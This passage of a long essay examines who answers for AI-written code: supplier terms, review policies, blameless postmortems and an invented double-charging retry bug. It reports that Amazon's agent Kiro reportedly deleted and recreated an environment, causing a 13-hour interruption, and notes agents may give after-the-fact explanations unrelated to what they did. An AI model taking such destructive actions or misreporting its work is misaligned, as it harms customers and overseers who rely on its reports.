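| Chromium | The human behind the account | Must be able to answer questions | Not required | Optional, but authors should flag doubtful parts | Two committers, including the author | Loss of committer status, then a possible ban |
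| Home Office | The team | The team must be confident it understands | Required | Required | Approval by qualified people | None |
| GitLab (one team) | Nobody named | Not mentioned | Not required | When AI contributed meaningfully | Standard review | None |
| PostHog | Nobody named | Not mentioned | Reviewer checks them and runs the code | Not required | For almost all changes | None |

These are only the rules in each AI or review policy. An organisation may well require tests somewhere else in its handbook.

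### Penalties, and time to comply

Chromium's policy is the only one in the table that sets a penalty. A person may lose committer status if their account sends out changes they don't understand. Further violations after a warning may lead to a ban.

An author breaks Chromium's rule by submitting code without understanding it. One who understood the retry code but didn't think of a slow reply would have broken no rule, even if many customers paid twice. Chromium also expects authors to be able to answer a reviewer's questions, and it requires an agent's human operator to reply when a person comments on the agent's change. This helps reviewers find violations, because a few questions about a difficult function will often show whether the author has read it.

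Elsewhere, an engineer who ignored the policy would presumably face the employer's ordinary disciplinary process, or just lose colleagues' trust. Both can be consequences in Bovens's sense, but a new employee couldn't tell from the policy whether submitting one unread change would lead to an informal warning or dismissal.

A more serious omission is that none of the policies in the table sets aside time for the reading it requires or limits how many changes one person may have to answer for. Mozilla does ask for small, focused patches, which makes each one easier to read. But Tom had about 25 hours of reading to do in eight hours, and a rule making somebody "fully responsible" doesn't reduce the reading or add time for it.

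PostHog's *10,000 PRs a month is easy* describes developers with perhaps 40 pull requests open at once. If a second engineer spent 15 minutes running and trying to break each change, 10,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a month. A hundred engineers could do that in about six hours a week each, so the handbook's rule isn't unrealistic. But it would take planning, and the same handbook tells reviewers to emphasize getting something out quickly. PostHog's agents already keep branches up to date, get CI passing and make sure that someone has acted on reviews. This saves the author a lot of tedious work but does little to reduce the second engineer's.

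The Ministry of Justice's framework for governing AI requires the organisation to give staff the training and resources to carry out their governance duties. It mentions understanding bias and assessing vendors, but not time to review code changes.

In *AI coding policy*, a message to Chromium's developers, Byers (2025) reported that code owners were finding review harder as the number of changes rose and the quality of some fell. He encouraged reviewers to ask politely, before spending their own time, "have you thoroughly reviewed this CL yourself already?" (A CL, or changelist, is Chromium's equivalent of a pull request.) This lets a reviewer hand work back to the author.

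Oxide protects its engineers differently, by promising not to make them use language models. An engineer who can refuse the tool has some control over how much generated code they are responsible for. The same rule about responsibility would have been much harder on engineers at the company He and colleagues studied, where management wanted twice as many pull requests per engineer.

### What suppliers promise

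A company that buys a coding agent might hope to share responsibility with its maker. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined the February 2026 versions of 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. He and a second researcher read the documents separately, sorted the clauses by subject and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed.

Suppliers usually give the user whatever rights they hold in the output, and make the user responsible for whether it is correct and legal. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign the output to the user, who "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". Replit warns that its AI's code may be wrong or incomplete, and accepts no liability for its accuracy. GitHub's Copilot terms require users to make sure suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

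The suppliers' terms differ mostly in who pays if somebody sues. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains all require users to indemnify them, which means covering the supplier's losses from certain claims. JetBrains extends this to claims about the user's inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers enterprise customers some protection against claims over output, but withdraws it if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater, but this cap may not apply to a company with a commercial contract.

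Treude mainly criticizes the terms for treating delegation to an agent as ordinary tool use. They make the user as responsible for an agent's afternoon of planning, editing and running commands as for one suggested line. He thinks this allocation is coherent when a person closely supervises the tool, but less so as agents do more alone, because the terms assume that users can check the output. He suggests that teams record, as the work happens, who is responsible for starting an action, approving a plan, making the change and merging it.

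Suppliers have a reasonable case for leaving responsibility for the code with the customer. Only the shop knows that its payment company sometimes replies late, and only the shop can decide how thoroughly to test payments. A supplier that insured every customer against every bug would have to charge for it. Still, Treude notes that developers may see their obligations only when they create an account, because the products rarely mention them.

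### Nine events and two questions

Farrag and Saber followed Treude's suggestion and looked for responsibility at particular steps in the work. They archived 121 items: documentation for four coding agents (GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's platform controls, and 18 policy documents from seven suppliers.

They divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the code, opening the pull request, running the checks, and reviewing, approving, merging and deploying the change. For each event, they noted who may act, whose identity the platform records, who must check the work and what evidence remains. They noted whom the supplier's terms make responsible only once per supplier, because no contract divides responsibility by event.

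Five of the nine events, including review and merge, appear nowhere in the 18 policy documents. Words for the other four appear with different meanings. For instance, "assignment" means the transfer of a contract or licence, and "approval" means consent to a legal settlement or something similar. The suppliers' terms attach responsibility to output in general, so the shop's lawyer couldn't tell from them whether the duty to check applies when Nadia commits the code, when Tom approves it or when Ines merges it.

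Farrag and Saber first ranked checks on one scale, from enforced to advised to absent. One Cursor product didn't fit, so they split the scale into two questions, asking whether the system blocks the change until the check happens and whether a person performs the check.

| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| The change waits for it | An approval, where the repository requires one | Required tests; Cursor's approving agent |
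| The change can go ahead without it | Advice to review before merging | Cursor's Bugbot, which flags possible bugs |

A manager needs to ask whether human review is compulsory. A company may require approval but have Cursor's agent give most of the approvals, or it may have people review the code only when they choose to.

Farrag and Saber tabulated 18 mechanisms, 15 of which hold work back until a check has happened. According to the documentation, 13 of those 15 can be turned off or bypassed, or are off until the customer turns them on. A second person independently classified most of the mechanisms and agreed on 23 of 25 decisions, so the classification is fairly reliable for a study of this kind.

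### Cursor's approving agent

Cursor's PR Routing & Approval is the product that didn't fit the scale. The customer writes approval criteria and sets the highest risk level the agent may approve. The agent classifies each pull request by risk and approves those that meet the criteria, but withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported something that needs a person's attention. According to Cursor's documentation, the product doesn't replace a full code review.

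Cursor's terms of service, last updated in August 2026, make the customer "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions" (clause 1.4).

Suppose the shop turns the product on and lets it approve low-risk changes. Nadia's agent writes the retry code, and the approving agent rates it low-risk and approves it. The approval satisfies the repository's rule, Ines merges the change, and customers pay twice. If the shop complains that Cursor's own product evaluated the code, Cursor can point out that the shop agreed to be responsible for evaluating it.

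This looks like a contradiction, but Farrag and Saber don't call it one. On the ordinary reading of a contract, somebody who is responsible for evaluating a thing stays responsible after delegating the job, whether to a colleague or to the supplier's own software. A landlord who hires a company to inspect the boiler still answers to the tenants for it. (It is a little odd that the inspection company also wrote the clause saying so.)

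Clause 1.7 makes customers solely responsible for the consequences if they switch on a feature that runs suggested code without anyone reviewing it, and expects them to have safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. But approving a pull request isn't running code, so on an ordinary reading the clause doesn't cover an agent that approves changes. The shop's duty when an agent approves a change therefore rests on clause 1.4 alone, which doesn't settle whether choosing a risk level once, months earlier, counts as evaluating that change.

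Farrag and Saber complain that the platform stores the same kind of approval whether a person studied the change or the agent classified it, so nobody can tell from the approval whether the shop itself evaluated anything. The audit log's marker for AI agents may not help either, because Cursor's automations run under the login of whoever set them up until a team takes them over. An agent's approval could therefore carry Ines's name, much as the Bashi AI approvals carried Manji's.

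Most of this case rests on one page of Cursor's documentation, as Farrag and Saber acknowledge, but GitHub and Anthropic now also offer agents that approve code changes. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit the intended use, so its customers could face the same argument over who answers for the code.

### GitHub's terms for individuals and for large customers

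Farrag and Saber's second case is GitHub, whose documentation describes an agent that writes commits and opens pull requests. But GitHub's terms of service describe a service that receives "input" and returns "output". The section on AI never uses the word "agent", and it makes the user responsible for reviewing, testing and validating output before using it.

GitHub's terms for large customers, which it replaced in March 2026, mention agents, but only those that customers build or install themselves. Farrag and Saber found no express duty to check output in the three documents that GitHub supplies directly to these customers. Large customers therefore apparently haven't agreed in writing to test Copilot's code, although people with personal accounts have.

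The bank shouldn't assume it has no duty to check the code, because other law may impose one and Farrag and Saber didn't retrieve the Microsoft terms to which GitHub's agreement refers. GitHub could have stated the duty explicitly, since business contracts don't always leave such duties to commercial law. Anthropic uses similar checking vocabulary in both its consumer and its commercial terms, and Sourcegraph's short AI terms for businesses make the customer "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use".

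Farrag and Saber found no record in the material they collected showing that a customer had carried out the check that the terms require. This finding needs some caution, because other readers refuted five of the study's eight formal claims that some documentation was missing. It is not one of those eight, and both Farrag and Saber read the agents' documentation in full without finding a counterexample. However, it covers only published documents, and a company could keep such a record itself.

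They also warn that GitHub keeps audit log entries for only 180 days, and conclude that nobody could tell from the published record who had approved a change seven months earlier. That seems too pessimistic, because reviews remain on the pull request, where researchers have counted them years later.

### When an outsider sues

A customer harmed by the shop's software does not care whether Nadia or Tom owned the change. In California, the customer would normally have to show that the shop was careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the existing rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill.

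California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) closed off one reply. Under the provision it added, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. So the shop couldn't blame its agent, but it could argue that a six-second reply was unforeseeable. (It would not want the payment company's documentation to mention slow replies.)

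The section doesn't mention code review, but an approval would matter as evidence of whether the shop took ordinary care. If Tom had asked about slow replies and tested one, the shop could use the record to show that it had taken care. The customer's lawyer could use the record against the shop if Tom had approved 600 lines in 90 seconds, or if an agent had approved them under his name.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Voss explains in *The Code You Did Not Write* that the directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes their producers liable for defects without proof of fault. If a defective product hurts someone, careful code review is therefore not a defence on its own.

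Review could still affect whether a court finds a defect. Voss writes that a court may presume a defect if the producer can't show that it followed the required processes, and concludes that failing to review code becomes, in effect, evidence against the producer. That conclusion holds only as far as the law requires review. Voss expects a companion law, the Cyber Resilience Act, to supply the required processes. The double payment probably wouldn't support a claim anyway, because the Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and the shop's customers lost only money. A faulty update to an insulin pump would be much more likely to support one.

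### The firm's liability and the employee's accountability

In Cursor's terms, "you" ordinarily means the organisation that signed up, as Farrag and Saber point out. The shop therefore made the promise to evaluate suggestions, while Tom promised Cursor nothing and has probably never read the terms. Customers would also normally sue the shop, because an employer is usually liable to outsiders for its staff's mistakes at work.

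Whether Tom then has to explain himself, or loses the right to approve payment code, depends on his employment contract, the shop's policy and how his managers apply it. AB 316 stops the shop from blaming the agent in court, but it doesn't require the shop to blame Tom.

Legal liability and responsibility under company policy can each arise without the other. The shop might have to compensate customers even though everyone had followed its policy, or it might discipline Nadia for submitting code she hadn't read even though the code worked and caused no losses. Both kinds of responsibility fall on a freelancer with a personal account, who is the supplier's customer, the likely defendant and the only person who could have read the diff.

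## Outages, blameless postmortems and personal ownership

Before the shop decides whether to discipline anyone, it needs to find out how a retry that two people had looked at came to charge customers twice. Nadia, Tom and Ines know most of the answer, but how much they tell will probably depend on what they expect to happen to them. Blameless postmortems are meant to make it safe to be honest, whereas "You merged it, you own it" sounds like a threat of punishment.

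### Why punishment hides causes

John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, explained blameless postmortems in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, an essay for the company's engineering blog. Engineers whose actions had contributed to an accident described what they did and when, what they saw happen, and what they had expected and assumed. Etsy promised not to punish them for anything in that account.

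The reason for avoiding blame was practical. Engineers who expect a reprimand leave things out, so the company never learns how the failure happened and somebody else repeats it. Allspaw describes a cycle in which engineers trust their managers less after a punishment and stop talking openly about how they work. The managers then know less about the system's weaknesses, which makes another failure, and another punishment, more likely.

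Suppose Tom read only the description of Nadia's change because nine other changes were waiting. If he expects to lose his right to approve payment code, he has a strong reason to say that he read the diff and missed the problem, and GitHub's records would not show otherwise. The shop might then train its reviewers to think about slow replies without ever learning that the queue was the reason Tom skipped the diff.

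Allspaw also doubts that fear makes people careful. He quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who holds that people have accidents because they believe that an accident can't happen, that it has nothing to do with what they are doing, or that the likely benefit is well worth the risk. Hollnagel doesn't consider this gambling, but the third belief sounds rather like it, and a reviewer who approves a long change unread to clear the queue may be gambling in this way.

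### Finding causes and assigning the work

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on running large services, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, its causes, the response, and the actions planned to prevent a recurrence. Teams decide in advance which incidents need one. Google's usual triggers include any data loss and any release the on-call engineer has to roll back, so Ines's revert would qualify. The people writing a postmortem assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete.

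Allspaw calls the result a "second story". The first story of an accident ends with somebody's error, but to write the second, investigators treat that error as a symptom and ask why the action made sense at the time. In a talk published by IT Revolution, a former Etsy employee recalls an engineer who, a couple of weeks into the job, made a change that took the whole site down for over an hour. The typical write-up would be that a recently hired engineer made a change to production, which doesn't explain how a newcomer's change could take down the site.

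Google gives a fuller example in a later workbook chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers, and an automated process had erased the disks but failed at a later step, so they ran it again. By then, the list of active machines in the rack was empty. The software treated an empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it erased every machine of that type in the world. Reprimanding whoever reran the process would not have fixed the software.

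Google spent several weeks adding checks, and says that these greatly reduced the damage when something similar happened three years later. This is better evidence for postmortems than its general claim that they have led to fewer outages, for which it gives no figures. However, other changes at the company during those three years may also have reduced the damage.

Each action in a good postmortem has one owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that somebody can verify. Google published a deliberately bad postmortem that includes the action "make humans less error-prone", which has no end state anyone could verify.

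### Which kinds of ownership survive

Owning a change can mean having to check it, explain it or repair it, or being open to blame if it fails. Of these, only blame clearly conflicts with a blameless postmortem. Engineers can explain a change more easily when doing so won't get them punished. Allspaw insists that engineers remain "very much on the hook" for making the company safer, and Google assigns every repair to a named person.

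Reviewers also still have a duty to check the code. The shop can require them to read every line of payment code, ask Tom whether he did, and have him help fix whatever stopped him, all without disciplining him.

The merge rule causes trouble when a team uses it to decide who owns a failure before anyone has investigated. If Ines owns the failure because she approved the merge, the team may stop looking for the cause. She could still coordinate the postmortem, since Google recommends that a single person be responsible for each one.

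A strict version of the rule can also penalise people for behaving well. A Google engineer released a change that took down a critical service, noticed, and rolled it back within four minutes. According to Google, he received two bonuses from colleagues and applause at a company-wide meeting. A manager who counted failed releases against the people who made them would have marked him down.

### Amazon's December disruption

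In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI tools. According to The Standard's summary, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

In a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false".

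The rebuttal doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. It says a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. It calls the interruption "brief" without giving a length.

Both accounts could therefore be right, if Kiro chose to delete the environment and the permissions let it. Amazon presents user error and AI as alternatives, but a blameless postmortem could list both the permissions and the agent's choice as contributing causes. "User error" is also a first story, although Amazon went further than telling the user to be careful and added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

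### The March outages and the reported sign-off rule

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes two outages in March. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was part of the trigger. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. Shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours.

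Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and mentioned new uses of AI for which Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

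The newspaper also reported a new rule, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputes most of this:

| What the press reported | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a trend of retail outages | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
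| Junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | False; Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
| The outages involved AWS | False; they were limited to the retail store's systems |
| Amazon called a special meeting about the outages | The meeting takes place every week and routinely reviews incidents |

In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the weakness in the systems may explain why the error did so much damage, but the AI tool's advice helps explain why the engineer made it.

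Amazon's denial is also limited to outages from a single week, while the briefing note reportedly described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. The earlier incidents may or may not have involved AI-written code.

Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule doesn't rule out other new approvals. NDTV says Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 critical systems, under which two people must review each change and engineers must document it in an internal tool. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". These requirements cover every change to those systems, whether or not AI was used, so Amazon could have introduced them and still be telling the truth. Amazon's reply to Canadian Occupational Safety was even narrower, saying only that it was inaccurate to suggest that junior and mid-level staff need senior sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change. The sign-off rule is best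 treated as a reported plan that Amazon denies having adopted.

### What another approver could have fixed

Requiring a senior approver would not have prevented Amazon's 5 March outage if the change skipped the approval process altogether. Amazon needed a system that blocks unapproved changes from being deployed.

The wiki incident is more promising, because an experienced engineer might have known that the page was out of date. But if Amazon is right that no AI-written code was involved, a rule about AI-assisted changes might not have applied to someone who acted on an AI's advice. Correcting the wiki would have helped everyone who relied on it, including senior engineers.

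In December, a second person could have stopped the deletion if Kiro had needed approval for it. Narrower permissions would have stopped it even if that person had been tired and approved it.

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether they know something the first doesn't. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of bug half the time. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it only a quarter of the time. But if they miss it for the same reason, such as not knowing that a payment company can reply late, two reviewers are no better than one. They may be worse if each checks less carefully because the other is there.

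Senior engineers also have limited time. One who signs off for six colleagues, each submitting ten changes a week, would spend 15 hours a week on reviews at 15 minutes per change. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, though Roytburg doesn't say how many of those employees could have reviewed code.

By October 2026, Amazon was telling its engineers that their results mattered more than their tools. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) says it is best to measure engineers by long-term outcomes, and calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed. Outcomes are surely a better measure than the number of approvals someone has given. But an outage is an outcome too, and an engineer who expects to be marked down for one has the same reason to keep quiet that Allspaw described.

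### One billing failure, written up twice

In this version of the shop's accident, also invented, the programmer is an agent. Nadia tells it to "retry payments that fail". It submits 340 lines, 300 of them tests, and every test passes. Tom, who has nine other pull requests waiting, approves the change after 11 minutes, and Ines merges it at 16:40. The first customer pays twice at 18:05, and the first complaint arrives at 19:20. By the time Ines reverts the change at 19:50, 312 customers have paid twice.

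A postmortem that looked for personal fault might read:

> Nadia submitted an agent's code without understanding how it handled slow replies. Tom approved it after 11 minutes and did not test it. Ines merged it without checking it herself. All three must take more care with AI-written code, and Tom may no longer approve changes to payments.

A blameless one might read:

> The server retried any payment that got no reply within five seconds, but the payment company can collect the money and confirm it after that. Its documentation explains this, but the agent's instructions didn't mention it. In our tests, the simulated payment company answers immediately or never, so no test covered a late reply. The reviewer had nine other changes waiting and relied on the tests. We had no alert for duplicate charges, so we learned of them from a customer 75 minutes after the first one.

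The first version doesn't explain why three competent people let the change through, so its remedies consist of changing the people. It is still tempting because everything in it about the evening is true.

| Version | Action | Owner | Finished when | If a payment is confirmed late again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fault | Take more care with AI-written code | All three | Nobody can tell | Safe only if somebody thinks of it |
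| Personal fault | Stop Tom approving payment changes | Their manager | His permissions change | Depends on whoever replaces him |
| Blameless | Send both attempts with the same identifier | Nadia | A test with a six-second reply produces one charge | The payment company recognises the repeat and charges once |
| Blameless | Add late replies to the simulated payment company | Tom | CI runs that test on every payment change | CI blocks an unsafe retry before the merge |
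| Blameless | Alert the on-call engineer to duplicate charges | Ines | A staged duplicate sets off the alert within five minutes | Fewer customers pay twice |
| Blameless | Limit how many payment reviews one person has waiting | Their manager | The review tool enforces the limit | Reviewers have more time, but may still miss it |

Removing Tom may make things worse, because he now knows more about late replies than anyone who could replace him. The new test will work no matter who writes or reviews the next retry, even after Tom has left the company. The blameless version also gives Nadia, Tom and Ines more to do than just promising to be careful would.

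A postmortem written in blameless language can still produce poor action items. The shop could have written "improve testing of AI-generated code", which is as vague as telling people to be careful, or added another approver who knew no more about late replies than Tom did.

The agent has no job to lose, so it has no motive to conceal anything, and a saved transcript may show exactly what it did. But if Nadia asks it the next day why it ignored late replies, it will come up with an explanation then, which may have little to do with what happened. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) argues that people know how to reason about their colleagues' behaviour, while agents can pursue a goal in ways that no human would expect. Asking why an action made sense at the time may therefore reveal less about an agent than it would about Tom. But the shop can test the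 agent in a way it can't test a person, by giving it the original task twenty times, then twenty more with the payment company's rule included, and counting the unsafe retries.

Hochstein expects worse once companies let agents repair live systems themselves. In his scenario, agents respond to a failure they don't understand and make it worse before any person gets involved. The engineers who arrive then have to make sense of both the original fault and the attempted repairs. He says he has no idea how people will judge the agents' part in it.

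### What a survey of outages can show

In July and August 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months.

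The survey is not enough evidence for that headline. The 81% is the share of organisations that had at least one such incident, and large organisations have many incidents. Suppose agents write half of a company's changes and their code is exactly as reliable as everyone else's. If the company has three incidents, each caused by a single change, the chance that at least one involves an agent's change is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). A survey could therefore find a figure like 81% even if AI had made no difference to reliability.

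To show that AI had caused additional outages, a study would have to compare failure rates for similar agent-written and human-written changes, or follow companies before and after they adopted the tools and account for the increase in code. Undo instead asked leaders for their impressions. The phrase "linked to" is also loose. An Amazon executive could have answered yes because of the wiki incident, even though Amazon says that AI-written code caused none of the outages it reviewed.

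The leaders also told Undo that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose a problem. These are estimates too, from people who mostly supervise the work, and Undo benefits if debugging looks hard. But the second figure is a reason to check an agent's account of a failure against the logs before writing it into a postmortem.

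### Whether anyone still answers for the failure

A customer who paid twice might read the shop's blameless postmortem and conclude that nobody was held accountable. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* describes executives with a similar objection, who ask why an engineer whose mistake caused an incident faced no repercussions. The objection has some theoretical support, since Bovens doesn't count an explanation as accountability unless the person giving it could face consequences.

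Allspaw answers that Etsy was trying to build a "just culture", which balances safety against accountability. Engineers answer for a mistake by giving a full account of it and helping to prevent the next one. Code for America calls this "forward-looking accountability". This arrangement probably meets Bovens's definition in a mild form, because Tom's colleagues can question him and think less of his reviewing, and he has to build the new test, but he keeps his job and his approval rights.

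A just culture doesn't excuse everything. The Friday Deploy gives the example of someone who bypasses three warnings before a destructive action, which suggests poor judgement. But if every example in the documentation includes the option that skips the warnings, the fault lies mostly with the documentation. By the same reasoning, the shop could fairly discipline Tom if he had plenty of time, knew that payment code needed a full reading, and approved the change without opening the diff. Its case would be much weaker if every reviewer did the same and managers praised them for their speed.

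Somebody has to decide which mistakes are honest. Allspaw would leave this to the engineers who do the work, because managers often don't know how it gets done. That is sensible in general but risky for code review, because a team whose members all skim agents' code may sincerely agree that skimming is acceptable.

The Friday Deploy suggests looking for patterns, arguing that a person who repeatedly causes incidents is probably the problem. A person's incident count needs to be compared with their share of the work. If Tom approves 60% of the shop's payment changes and is exactly as careful as everyone else, his name will appear on about 60% of its payment failures.

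Even a fair penalty gives people a reason to hide what they did. A committer who has broken Chromium's rule against submitting code they don't understand, for example, has good reason to be vague in a postmortem. An organization could reduce this incentive by handling misconduct separately and not using what people volunteer in a postmortem against them, but it would then sometimes fail to discipline someone who deserved it.

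Blamelessness is hardest to defend when it most benefits the people who control the system. If a postmortem finds that reviewers had too much to read, that implicates whoever set the workload, and "the system failed" can excuse that person as easily as it excuses Tom. The manager in the invented postmortem has a named task with an end state, so the shop can at least check whether it was done. When an incident repeats, Google tells teams to ask whether the earlier actions are taking too long and whether new features are taking priority over reliability. If customers pay twice again because the manager never limited the queue, that will be hard to call an honest mistake.

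## Whether it is fair to hold the reviewer responsible

Tom approved the agent's retry code in 11 minutes, and customers paid twice. The shop's postmortem was blameless, but a harsher employer would point out that his name is on the approval. People who think it would be unfair to blame him have different reasons, and what the shop should change depends on which reason is right.

### Blaming the nearest person

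A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down and the backup system started, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and let water drain away, and other valves that should have been open had been left closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water either, so they judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking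 there was too much water, they switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she objects that the public story concentrated on them even though the designers had left out the gauges and the managers had kept the plant running for weeks with a troublesome pipe. Tom's 300 passing tests were rather like the full tank, because they were reassuring but measured the wrong thing.

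Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. If people are most likely to blame the operator in the first few days, the shop has a good reason to finish its postmortem before anyone says whose mistake it was.

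### Decisions that nobody owns

Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, worries about the opposite outcome. In a 2025 Salon interview, *why the world stopped making sense*, he defines an accountability sink as an arrangement that produces a decision that no identifiable person owns.

The blog post *Accountability sinks* quotes an example from the book *The Unaccountability Machine*. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam without import papers. The airport couldn't forward them to the customer in Athens, and nobody could correct the error or send them back, so staff put them all through an industrial shredder on the orders of a Dutch government department. The airline, KLM, later called the order unethical and said its employees had been formally correct to obey it but had made an "assessment mistake".

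Davies points out that the only safeguard was a vague expectation that the staff would disobey an order that looked grotesque enough. He doesn't think anyone can realistically follow orders 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth. A reviewer who has approved 99 good changes from the same agent is in a similar position, although the reviewer's job explicitly includes using judgement.

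Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes a passage from the book saying that a sink also has to stop complaints from affecting the system. Davies told Salon that he set out to condemn such arrangements, then realised that a modern economy can't run without some of them. A judge, for instance, should follow the written law and not a personal whim. Davies now thinks the urgent task is to restore the link between the people a decision affects and the people who could change it.

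(The term also has a second, confusing use. Blodgett (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur*, reports that the writer Cory Doctorow applies "accountability sink" to the person who gets blamed when an AI's mistake slips past them, such as a radiologist who signs a diagnosis. That is much closer to Elish's idea than to Davies's.)

### Approving faster than anyone can check

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) looks at the moment of approval and distinguishes authority from capacity. Authority is the formal right to put a decision into effect. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what a change does and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has been made but no single person or body had both.

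Their argument that agents create such vacuums runs as follows:

1. Let G be the number of decisions that need approval each week, and H the number a reviewer can properly check. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand every change.
2. A company can raise G almost without limit by running more agents in parallel. H grows, at best, in line with the number of reviewers.
3. When G exceeds H by more than some factor τ, the time for each decision drops below the minimum needed to understand it.
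4. The company still requires an approval, so the reviewer relies on passing tests and the agent's report that it has finished. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review.
5. After a failure, the company adds more automated checks. The reviewer now has more green ticks to look at and no more time, so spends less of it on the code. As reviewers get used to working this way, H itself falls.

The argument contains no data. Romanchuk and Bondar say that the vacuum follows from their assumptions and doesn't need empirical validation, but step 3 seems to need some. They describe a sudden change of regime at τ but don't measure the change or estimate τ. Tom receives about three times as much code as he can read, and the paper offers no way to tell whether that is too much. He could also read a third of the changes properly, and then the vacuum would cover only the rest.

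Step 5 is plausible but untested. A check can make some reading unnecessary as well as replace it, and a single test with a six-second reply would have stopped the double payment without anybody understanding the code better. Romanchuk and Bondar could accept this, since their claim is about who can answer for a change, not how many bugs get through.

The larger gap is that the paper takes pressure for speed as a starting condition. A reviewer's capacity depends on the time available, and somebody decides how much to allow. If Tom's manager could have given him another day, the manager partly caused the vacuum.

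### The same approval under each account

| Account | What happens at the shop | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral crumple zone | The shop announces a reviewer's error and takes away Tom's approval rights | Tom takes the blame for poor instructions, inadequate tests and a long queue, which other people largely controlled |
| Accountability sink | Nadia says the change was reviewed, Tom says it met the rules, and Ines says it was approved | Nobody answers, and the customers' complaints don't reach anyone who could change the process |
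| Responsibility vacuum | Tom is willing to answer but can't say why he thought the code was safe, because he had no time to find out | Nobody who could approve the change was in a position to judge it |

The responsibility vacuum exists at 16:40, when Ines merges the change. If the manager wants someone to blame, Tom becomes a moral crumple zone by the next morning and takes the blame. If everyone would rather not discuss it, the result is an accountability sink, in which no one is held responsible.

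The obvious fix for an accountability sink can create a moral crumple zone. The shop could stop people from passing the blame around by declaring that Tom answers for every payment change he approves, and customers would then know who was responsible. But unless he also got more time and a say over the queue, he would be taking the blame for things he couldn't control.

### When blaming an approver is fair

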